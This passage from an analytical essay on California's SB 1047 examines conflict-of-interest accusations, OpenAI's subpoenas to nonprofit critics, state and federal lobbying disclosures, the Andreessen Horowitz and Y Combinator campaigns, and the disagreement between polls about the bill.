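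If Ball's figures are right, Open Philanthropy had twice funded an organisation that later sponsored a Wiener bill or set up an affiliate that did. This might have made Wiener readier to take a call from CAIS, or to trust people from the same circles. But the grants went to housing groups, and Ball did not describe any contact between Wiener and the donors. High rents are reason enough for a San Francisco politician to support home building. The grants also do little to explain why Wiener agreed with the donors about AI, since someone could share all their views on zoning and still think them badly wrong about AI.

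The suggestion about enforcement jobs was a prediction that nobody can check, because the bill was vetoed. Ball did not name anyone who wanted such a job. The August amendments also left fewer of these jobs to fill by dropping the planned Frontier Model Division. Someone close to CAIS might still have filled the AI safety seat on the Board of Frontier Models, but would have needed other members' votes to change anything.

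### Gray Swan

The most detailed accusation concerned Hendrycks's own finances. He had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that operated out of public view while he promoted SB 1047. On 2 July 2024 he testified for the bill before a judiciary committee, and Gray Swan announced its launch two weeks later. Legislators at the hearing would have had little way of knowing about his stake unless he told them.

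The company's first products were Shade, which searches AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. The June amendments to SB 1047 had just added mandatory outside audits. Pirate Wires argued that the bill would create a market for tools like these, and that Hendrycks could gain money and power if his company's methods became the standard for judging models safe. The first version of the article also said that the Frontier Model Division could choose the auditors. Pirate Wires later corrected this claim. The correction removed the most worrying possibility, that a new state agency would send customers to a company whose co-founder had helped design the agency.

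Hendrycks replied on X that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm such as PricewaterhouseCoopers might do. The auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", and would not judge whether the testing had been good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any work of that kind. Pirate Wires countered that an accountant would still need test results, and that a tool like Shade could supply them. It also pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", while he had called himself just an advisor.

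Hendrycks seems to have been right about the audits, since checking whether a company had followed its own safety protocol is roughly the task he described. But developers would also have had to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so the bill could have increased demand for testing tools regardless of who did the audits. The size of that increase is uncertain, because companies rich enough to train a covered model can build their own tests. Gray Swan was already finding customers without the bill, including the British government, which had given it a contract for about £129,000.

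On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) said in a statement that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and had a business model independent of the bill. It said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid advisor. He appears to have done so. In November, when he became an advisor to the data company Scale AI, he told Goldman that he had no equity there, "as with other advisory roles". Scale AI was paying him $12 a year, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI paid him $1.

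Hendrycks had a conflict of interest while he held the stake, and he gave it up only after journalists had written about it. The evidence that he shaped the bill for profit is weaker. Pirate Wires did not report that he had asked for the audit requirement. He also gave up his shares a month before the final votes, when the bill still had a good chance of becoming law, although he may have done so to avoid more bad publicity for the bill. Pirate Wires did not claim that Open Philanthropy or its funders owned any part of Gray Swan, so the episode is little evidence about the donors.

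### What the donors stood to gain

Open Philanthropy had links to AI companies, although a foundation that gives its money away has no obvious profit to make from AI safety rules. It was an early backer of OpenAI, granting it $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant did not buy shares, because OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. Moskovitz's personal investment in Anthropic in 2021 gave him a stake in a company that SB 1047 would have regulated. Karnofsky was also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

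These links do not easily support the claim of a commercial motive for the bill. SB 1047 would have added to Anthropic's costs and legal risks, and the company gave it only measured support. OpenAI opposed it. An investor in Anthropic might still have profited if the rules had hurt Anthropic's competitors more, but someone who cared only about returns would have had simpler ways to spend $12 million than funding philosophy fellowships and giving general support to a safety charity.

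The evidence of ideological influence is much stronger. Open Philanthropy had made AI and biosecurity two of its priorities, and the bill's critical harms covered both but left out discrimination and job losses. The donors had paid for much of the expertise on catastrophic risk, so a legislator who sought it was likely to find people who shared the donors' concerns, even if nobody asked for a clause or attached a condition to a grant.

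This is also the most persuasive part of Ball's argument, and it does not depend on his claims about housing or jobs. People will disagree about whether it counts as capture. Philanthropists helped build the environmental movement in much the same way, and few people would say they wrote every clean air law. The concern is more serious when no other experts are available, as Ball said was the case in 2023. By the summer of 2024, legislators were hearing from many people who disagreed with CAIS. They were also considering AB 2930, a separate bill on algorithmic bias, so the money for work on catastrophic risk had not pushed other worries about AI off the agenda.

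### OpenAI's subpoenas

The accusation continued after the bill failed. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that he described it as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires and named Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as backers. Open Philanthropy's four grants to CAIS total a little over 1 percent of that sum.

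By then OpenAI had begun using a lawsuit to find out who funded its critics, though it suspected commercial rivals more than effective altruists. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI had filed counterclaims against him in April (OpenAI, 2025). Encode, which was not a party to the case, had submitted an amicus brief supporting some of his claims.

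In August OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and on Calvin, who had moved there from the CAIS Action Fund. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode was then working on SB 53, a later California bill that required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it at the end of September.

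The blogger thezvi reproduced all nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*, a post highly critical of the company. Several concerned possible links to Musk, or to Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. Others were broader. OpenAI asked for the name of every donor to Encode, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and everything Encode had on SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

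*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas. Nearly a year after the veto, OpenAI reportedly demanded all documents and communications about SB 1047 from one of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was strange for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He wrote that subpoenas were routine, and that lawyers normally began with broad requests and then narrowed them. He denied that the aim was to fight regulation, and pointed out that OpenAI had told its employees they were free to support SB 1047. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told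 reporters that the main question was "who is really funding them", and whether those funders held shares in competitors, as The Decoder reported.

Some of Kwon's defence is hard to accept. He said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. But in a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs had proposed a way around the state's requirements (Lehane, 2025). California would treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53", so its interest did extend to the legislation.

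The amicus brief also does not explain the other subpoenas. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator who had worked with several of the recipients, pointed out that three of them had filed no brief in Musk's case: Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group Ekō and the watchdog group The Midas Project. Like Encode, all three had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon replied that such groups had backed Musk's position and that this raised questions about their funding.

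The recipients denied any connection to Musk. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and Encode refused to hand over documents. The San Francisco Foundation told Field it had informed OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of The Midas Project, said that it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk were the donor, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it." When Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

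OpenAI's suspicion of Musk had one weak basis. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the institute announced its grant to Encode ten years later. Buterin had given the institute far more in the meantime, so Musk's gift hardly makes Encode a front for him. There is more to O'Leary's question about shares in competitors, but the competitor is Anthropic. Tallinn has supported Encode through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Omidyar Network has also supported it. Both have invested in Anthropic, though neither link shows that an investor directed Encode's work.

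In August 2025 a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's takeover bid said the court was reconsidering, given the amount of discovery the company was "attempting to drive through this opening". James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant, and that small groups would find it expensive to comply with or contest them. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

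Kwon said in October that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. The verdict did not settle who had funded the company's nonprofit critics. OpenAI has continued to accuse Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries.

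## What lobbying disclosures show about spending on both sides

Supporters of SB 1047 said that the technology industry had bought the bill's defeat. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to disclose what they spend on lobbying. The disclosures show that technology companies spent heavily in Sacramento in 2024, but not how much of that money went on SB 1047. The largest figure was $10.7 million, which Google spent in three months, mostly on advertising against other bills.

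### How California's reports work

Lobbyists, lobbying firms and the organisations that employ them all report to the state every quarter. According to the California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Directory 2023 2024*, the reports cover the sources and amounts of lobbying payments, and the bills and state agencies that the lobbying concerned. The most useful is the lobbyist employer report, because it gives an organisation's total spending on influencing state government that quarter, along with a list of bills. Employers do not have to say how much they spent on each bill, as the nonprofit California news organisation CalMatters (2024) pointed out.

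If a company spends $300,000 in a quarter and lists 30 bills, its report would be the same whether it spent $200,000 of that on SB 1047 or made a single phone call about it. California also doesn't require employers to disclose which officials met their lobbyists or which lobbyist worked on which bill, according to CalMatters' (2025) analysis of the 2024 filings. Few employers volunteer whether they supported or opposed a bill, but the California Land Title Association listed SB 1047 under "Oppose".

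The total includes not only lobbyists' pay but also advertising and public campaigns meant to influence legislators, which can cost far more.

Payments to trade associations can also be counted twice, because both the payer and the association report them. Google reported the $7 million it paid to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA reported the same money when it spent it, so adding the two reports together gives $14 million. CalMatters put total lobbying in California at roughly $540 million for 2024, and acknowledged that this figure counts some payments more than once.

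### Google's third quarter

Before July 2024, Google had never spent more than $1.3 million in a single quarter on lobbying California's government, CalMatters (2024) reported. It averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of that year, then reported $10.7 million for July to September, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. Understandably, people took this spending for a campaign against the bill.

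But Google paid $7 million of that to CCIA and another $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran television and social media ads against two bills that would have made large technology platforms help pay for journalism. One could have cost Google tens of millions of dollars a year or more. State Senator Steve Glazer estimated that the other, his own, would raise $500 million a year from the major platforms. Both bills died after Google agreed in August to a much cheaper deal with the state. SB 1047 would not have imposed any immediate cost on that scale on Google, because no existing model was large enough to be covered.

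About $950,000 remains after subtracting the payments to the two associations. Google listed more than 30 bills, so splitting that amount evenly among them would put roughly $32,000 on SB 1047.

That calculation assumes that none of the money Google gave the associations went towards SB 1047. CCIA opposed the bill and listed it in its report alongside 24 other bills. But nearly all the money paid for advertising, and CalMatters linked the advertisements only to the journalism bills. Any error is probably small compared with $9.75 million, but even one percent of that sum would be about three times the $32,000 estimate.

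The even split is harder to defend. CalMatters described SB 1047 as another priority that summer, so it probably took more than a thirtieth of Google's effort. But part of the $950,000 paid for lobbying the governor's office and several state agencies, and some of that lobbying may have been unrelated to any of the listed bills. Even without the two large payments, Google spent about $690,000 more than in a typical quarter earlier that year. Some of the increase may have gone to SB 1047, but negotiating the journalism deal must also have taken lobbyists' time.

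Wiener did not think Google had lobbied the legislature very hard. He told CalMatters that the company seemed to care more about the journalism bills, and that its effort against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and was "much more online and on social media". His account is fairly credible, because his bill had just failed and he had reason to exaggerate the lobbying against it. But he was better placed to see lobbying of the legislature than of the governor, who vetoed the bill and whose office Google also lobbied.

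### Companies and trade associations

California Target Book, a political data service, collects the lobbying reports that mention a given bill. Its pages on three other technology bills of 2024 include many reports that also list SB 1047. The pages are titled *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*, *Public contracts* (on government purchases of automated systems) and *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*. An organisation that lobbied on SB 1047 but on none of those three bills would not appear on these pages.

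The table combines these lists with the totals CalMatters published. The partial figures are payments to outside lobbying firms, which are normally only part of an organisation's total. A dash means a figure is missing, not zero.

| Organisation | Stance on SB 1047 | Total state lobbying in 2024 | Bills listed | Partial figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Opposed | About $522,000 in Q1 and Q2 together; $10.7 million in Q3 | More than 30 in Q3 | — |
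| Meta | Opposed | Nearly $366,000 in Q3 | 29 in Q1, 34 in Q2, 30 in Q3 | $48,000 to one firm in Q1 |
| Amazon | Not stated in its filings | More than $918,000 in Q3 | 6 in Q4 | $72,000 to two firms in Q3 |
| Microsoft | Not stated in its filings | — | 15 in Q3 | — |
| OpenAI | Opposed | — | — | — |
| Anthropic | Measured support after amendments | — | — | — |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | — | — | — |
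| CCIA | Opposed | Nearly $7.4 million for the year, including Google's $7 million | 31 in Q1, 33 in Q2, 25 in Q3 | — |
| TechNet | Opposed | — | — | — |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | — | 21 in Q1, 25 in Q2, 30 in Q3 | $30,000 to one firm in Q1 |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | — | — | $15,000 to one firm in Q3 |
| CAIS Action Fund | Co-sponsor | — | — | $501,237 to outside lobbyists for the year, state and federal |
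| Encode Justice | Co-sponsor | — | — | — |
| Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsor | — | — | — |

Lobbying firms report what each client paid them, which gives a somewhat better idea of what lobbying on SB 1047 cost. IBM paid the firm Kahn, Soares & Conway $28,000 in the third quarter. The firm listed only three bills, and SB 1047 was the only one on which it reported lobbying the governor's office. IBM therefore spent at most $28,000 on SB 1047 through that firm, and probably at least several thousand. The California Chamber of Commerce paid its firm $15,000 for work on five bills. These sums are modest for such large organisations, but they exclude spending on in-house staff.

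Many companies that were unlikely to train a covered model listed the bill too. Dropbox and the business software companies Salesforce and Workday each listed it among just four bills, so they may have paid it more attention than Meta did. Snap listed it in the first quarter and then dropped it.

An organisation that lists a bill in its lobbying report may support it. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic fairness, listed SB 1047 in its third-quarter report, and its chief programme officer called the bill's passage "important progress", according to the public broadcaster KQED. A company's total lobbying spending can also include lobbying in favour of regulation. Microsoft listed both SB 1047 and AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content, in a single report, and KQED named Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of AB 3211.

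The lists of bills in lobbying disclosures may also include outdated entries. Amazon named SB 1047 as a subject of its lobbying in the last quarter of 2024, although Newsom had vetoed the bill on 29 September. The company may have discussed the veto with officials afterwards, or someone may have copied an old list.

Even a company that opposed SB 1047 may have cared about only part of it. The spring version of the bill would also have required cloud companies to publish their prices and banned them from discriminating between customers. In the committee analysis reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page, Economic Security California Action defended these rules by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models. Amazon and Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to follow the bill, unrelated to catastrophic risk.

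KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024. SB 1047 was already before the legislature, so it may have prompted the hire. But OpenAI also lobbied on AB 2930, the bill on algorithmic bias, and supported AB 3211, so it had other reasons to want a lobbyist there.

Companies can also leave lobbying to their trade associations. In a later dispute over data centres, Comstock's, a business magazine, found no filings showing that Google, OpenAI, Meta or Microsoft had lobbied legislators directly on the subject. Business groups that represent them, including the California Chamber of Commerce, lobbied instead. So a company with no filing on SB 1047 may still have paid for lobbying against it through membership fees. Those fees are even harder to assign to a particular bill than a lobbyist's time.

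Trade associations usually spend much less in Sacramento than CCIA did in 2024. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000, and CCIA reported $60,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. If TechNet and the Chamber of Progress spent at a similar rate in 2024, each would have spent about $400,000 on all its bills that year. CCIA's 2024 total was less than $400,000 without Google's money.

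### The co-sponsors and their allies

The co-sponsors' spending on SB 1047 is no easier to isolate. The CAIS Action Fund's tax return lists $501,237 for outside lobbyists in 2024 but does not separate state from federal lobbying. The Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, an online database entry, puts the Fund's federal lobbying that year at $490,000. Subtracting that figure from the first would not reliably give the California spending, because federal totals normally include an organisation's own staff as well as outside firms. Depending on how much the two figures overlap, the Fund could have paid outside lobbyists in California anywhere from almost nothing to several hundred thousand dollars.

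The Fund spent about $2.4 million in total in 2024. If its federal lobbying figure includes no state lobbying, it could have spent at most about $1.9 million on SB 1047. The true figure must be lower, because the $1.9 million also covers administration, research and other work unrelated to the bill.

There is no similarly useful ceiling for the other two co-sponsors, because Economic Security Project Action spends its budget mainly on national economic policy work and Encode Justice's budget is unknown.

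Some of the bill's other supporters had much larger lobbying operations. The service workers' union SEIU reported nearly $3.4 million of lobbying in California in 2024, more than three times what Amazon spent in its record quarter. SEIU took positions on hundreds of bills, so it would be wrong to count its whole total as money for SB 1047, just as it would be wrong to count Google's whole total as money against it.

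### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying is disclosed under a separate system, and spending on it could not have directly changed a vote in the California legislature, but it gives some idea of what each side could afford.

The CAIS Action Fund registered to lobby in Washington in September 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Politico reported that CAIS spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. If that was the Fund's spending, it must have gone on staff and other costs, since the Fund paid no outside lobbyists that year. The Fund's federal lobbying spending fell from $490,000 in 2024 to $420,000 in 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. In 2024, the Fund sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defence and general spending bills.

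Spending by AI companies and other businesses grew quickly over the same period. Lobbying firms in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total covers only outside firms. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that the largest technology companies had spent millions more on their own lobbying staff.

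Anthropic became one of the larger spenders. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024, about six weeks after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic spent $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. That is more than the CAIS Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025 combined. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI spent. Anthropic gave SB 1047 measured support, so spending by AI companies can't all be counted as opposition to regulation.

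The philanthropic side has lobbied in Washington more openly since the veto. Two reports for the second quarter of 2026 each show the Open Philanthropy Action Fund paying $110,000 to the Kyle House Group, a lobbying firm. Legis1, which summarises federal filings, noted that neither report listed a subject. Unless the second report duplicates the first, the Open Philanthropy fund spent $220,000 in three months, about twice the CAIS Action Fund's quarterly average in 2025. This spending came nearly two years after Newsom's veto and is not evidence that Open Philanthropy lobbied for SB 1047.

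### What ratio between the sides the filings support

The ratio of one side's spending to the other's varies widely depending on what is counted in the filings. One simple comparison is between the lobbying spending that Google, Amazon and Meta reported in California for the third quarter of 2024 and the CAIS Action Fund's payments to outside lobbyists, which averaged about $125,000 a quarter that year.

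| What counts as spending by the three companies | Amount | Ratio to the CAIS Action Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything they reported | About $12 million | 96 to 1 |
| Everything except Google's payments to the two associations | About $2.2 million | 18 to 1 |
| An even share for each bill | About $110,000 | 0.9 to 1 |

The last row uses 30 bills each for Google and Meta, and 14 for Amazon, which is how many two of its lobbying firms named between them. Amazon probably lobbied on more, in which case the row overstates its share for SB 1047.

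None of these ratios is a good estimate of the balance of spending on SB 1047. The companies' side leaves out OpenAI, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and every trade association, while the other side leaves out two co-sponsors and the Action Fund's own staff. The Action Fund's average also includes lobbying in Washington. The last row is especially unfair to the Fund because it divides the companies' spending by bill but not the Fund's. The range is still informative, because removing a single company's advertising money cuts the ratio by more than four fifths, and splitting the rest evenly among bills eliminates the industry's lead.

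The filings support the conclusion that the companies and associations that opposed SB 1047 had much more lobbying capacity in Sacramento than the bill's co-sponsors. The opponents employed several firms, followed dozens of bills at a time and could pay for more lobbying whenever they wanted. Google's third-quarter spending is good evidence of that capacity, even though most of it went to something other than SB 1047. But the filings cannot show that opponents outspent supporters on the bill by ten to one, or by any other ratio. Opponents probably spent more in total, but that is a guess based on their number and wealth.

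National figures give an even more lopsided ratio, but a less useful one. Lobbying firms earned $130 million from AI work in 2025, about 310 times the CAIS Action Fund's $420,000. This compares one nonprofit with every client that paid a firm to lobby on anything to do with AI, and those clients may have included other supporters of regulation. The lobbying also took place in a different city from the fight over SB 1047, after Newsom had vetoed the bill.

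Legislators' estimates of lobbying spending are also hard to verify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930, later said that social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of a session to fight her bill on children and chatbots. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* found that she seemed to have a point but that her figures were hard to confirm.

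Higher spending doesn't reliably win either. CalMatters compared organisations' positions on bills in 2023 and 2024 with the bills' outcomes. The Western States Petroleum Association spent $17.3 million on lobbying in 2024 and got the result it wanted about two thirds of the time. SEIU and the California Teachers Association, which each spent about a fifth as much, succeeded nearly 70 percent of the time. Money may still help, since the unions have other sources of influence, such as large memberships, and organisations may spend most on the bills they expect to lose.

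Success is also hard to define. CalMatters's success rates count a bill as a win for its supporters if it passes the legislature, even if the governor then vetoes it. SB 1047 therefore counts as a success for its co-sponsors and a failure for Google, although CalMatters also wrote, correctly, that Google got its way on the bill.

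## Letters, polls, advertising and venture capital campaigns

Much of the fight over SB 1047 took place in podcasts, open letters, polls and opinion articles. Lobbying reports are a poor record of this persuasion, and a founder who signs a letter for free doesn't file one.

### The campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, began its public campaign soon after the Senate passed the bill. In *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, which introduced a podcast episode on 6 June, Midha and Harris (2024) said the bill had attracted little attention before that vote. On 19 June, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a general partner at the firm, advised people who opposed the bill to read it, phone their Assembly member and post online. He also said that founders and investors felt "blindsided", although Wiener had published his outline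 nine months earlier.

Y Combinator released its founders' letter the same week. Luther Lowe, its head of public policy, called it a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours", according to the newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The letter was the incubator's first public statement on the bill. Wiener said he had asked Y Combinator for feedback in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed suggestions.

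Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) describes how Lowe went through the list of Y Combinator companies and asked those that the bill might affect to contact the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He then invited every AI founder living in Wiener's district to an event at the incubator's headquarters in late July. More than 100 founders came, as did Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Lowe wrote up the founders' complaints in a memo, noting that most of the founders were Wiener's constituents, and had it distributed around Sacramento. On 26 September, three days before the veto, Y Combinator's chief executive Garry Tan sent Newsom a letter at Lowe's urging.

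The founders' letters were only partly "grassroots." The founders may well have meant what they wrote, but a professional found them and told them whom to write to, as unions and charities do with their members.

The campaign seems to have turned the balance of registered opinion against the bill. In June, 39 organisations had registered support and 21 some form of opposition. By the end of August, more than 150 organisations and individuals had taken a position, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Unless the two tallies were counted differently, nearly all the growth was among opponents. Nichole Rocha, a tech policy advocate, told Bloomberg that she had never seen the startup community join big technology companies in fighting a bill.

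Neither firm has published what its campaign cost. Y Combinator's may have been cheap, since it relied on one policy chief, an event in the company's own building and the founders' unpaid time. The American Prospect reported that both firms also hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom, and that this was Y Combinator's first formal lobbying in California. In a September press release, Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, described a "multi-million dollar campaign" by a few wealthy companies, but the release gave no supporting figures.

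Little of the known advertising was about SB 1047. Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, reported in July 2024 that the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, had spent more than $150,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation. The group used them to warn about China and "anti-innovation" laws in general, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as spending against this bill.

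Supporters ran a campaign too. On a website called *Help spread the word!*, they asked online influencers to post short videos urging Newsom to sign, and offered them talking points or a script.

### How the claims compared with the bill

Wiener responded to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), calling several of their claims false and asking for specific amendments instead. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, compared opponents' claims with the bill's text and mostly sided with him.

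The claim about jail was the least accurate. The founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to sign statements about their models' risks under penalty of perjury. But perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who made an honest but wrong prediction would not have been guilty. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) came closer, listing "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities", but it left out that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

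Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the argument in its 2 August reply to Wiener (a16z, 2024). The firm argued that company officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks and might fear prosecution if they left out a remote danger. It predicted that lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, making the statements less useful. That is a reasonable worry about how people behave under a vague rule, though Brookings pointed out that perjury convictions are rare. Legislators removed the perjury provision later that month.

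Midha also said developers would have to "prove that their models can’t possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes in the bill. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", which, according to its text, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Opponents had a stronger case about the shutdown requirement, which they said would stop companies from releasing open models. Wiener replied that the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the requirement did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. But the amendments set that limit only for derivatives of a covered model, and a16z pointed out that the requirement to be able to shut down "a covered model" itself had no such limit. Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous, and legislators added the missing limit in August. Even after that change, releasing a dangerous model without restrictions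 might have counted as a failure to take reasonable care. Brookings noted that people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

The campaign's most common claim was that the bill would hurt startups. After legislators added the $100 million cost threshold, the bill applied directly to very few companies, if any. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups had raised more than $100 million to pay for training, but a startup could raise that much without spending it on one model. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But those models had used that much compute in their original training, whereas the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed. The firm correctly said that the bill did not yet set a minimum cost for fine-tuning.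 The August amendments set one at $10 million.

In the Q&A with Midha, the a16z interviewer claimed that under the bill's parameters an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat. The interviewer was confusing a computer's speed with the total number of operations in a training run. At a billion operations a second, roughly the G4's speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take about three billion years.

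Opponents can fairly reply that earlier drafts were broader. The original bill defined covered models by compute alone, so it could have reached smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Under the May version, a developer could also remain liable for a model no matter how much someone else had altered it. Brookings acknowledged both points. Some critics changed their minds as the bill was amended. After the August amendments, Samuel Hammond, a think tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called it "very reasonable", according to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. But the earlier drafts don't excuse the claim about jail, because the meaning of perjury had not changed.

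Wiener's letter also contained an error. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. Brookings explained that, until the August amendments, the bill would also have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Startup founders who relied on the letter would have thought the bill weaker than it was.

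### Why the polls disagreed

Just before the final Assembly vote, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) publicised a poll in which 46 percent of likely voters opposed SB 1047 and 28 percent supported it. The CAIS Action Fund had commissioned a poll in May that found 77 percent support. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, produced several other surveys.

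| Commissioned or run by | Pollster | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIS Action Fund | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| CalChamber | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
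| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% | Not given |
| AIPI, with wording agreed with Dean Ball | AIPI | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), a memo by CalChamber's pollster, gives the full wording of the poll. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make "small startup companies" pay fines in the tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Finally, they read that some people thought such rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question was "do you support or oppose a proposal like SB 1047?"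 The poll's wording did not mention catastrophic harm, the $100 million threshold or any argument for the bill.

A CalChamber spokesperson told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. The size of the fines in the question was roughly right, but small startups would probably not have faced them, because they could apply only to a developer that had spent over $100 million on computing for a single model.

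The sponsors' question was also one-sided, mainly because of what it left out. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal that would require companies building the "next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the Attorney General could hold it accountable if it did not. The question did not mention costs, open-source software, a new agency or any opposition to the proposal.

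In AIPI's *Poll* of early August, 65 percent of voters supported the bill. Less than a week later, CalChamber's pollster found 28 percent support. Opinion can't have changed that much in so short a time, and sampling error would account for only a few points of the gap. The two polls may have reached somewhat different people, but their wording is a much more likely explanation.

AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, suggests why wording could matter so much. When asked about individual parts of the bill, 74 percent of respondents supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53 percent supported creating the Frontier Model Division, the agency CalChamber's question began with. Opinions also seem to have been weakly held. After reading arguments from both sides, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 47 percent of the same respondents wanted their representatives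 to vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure.

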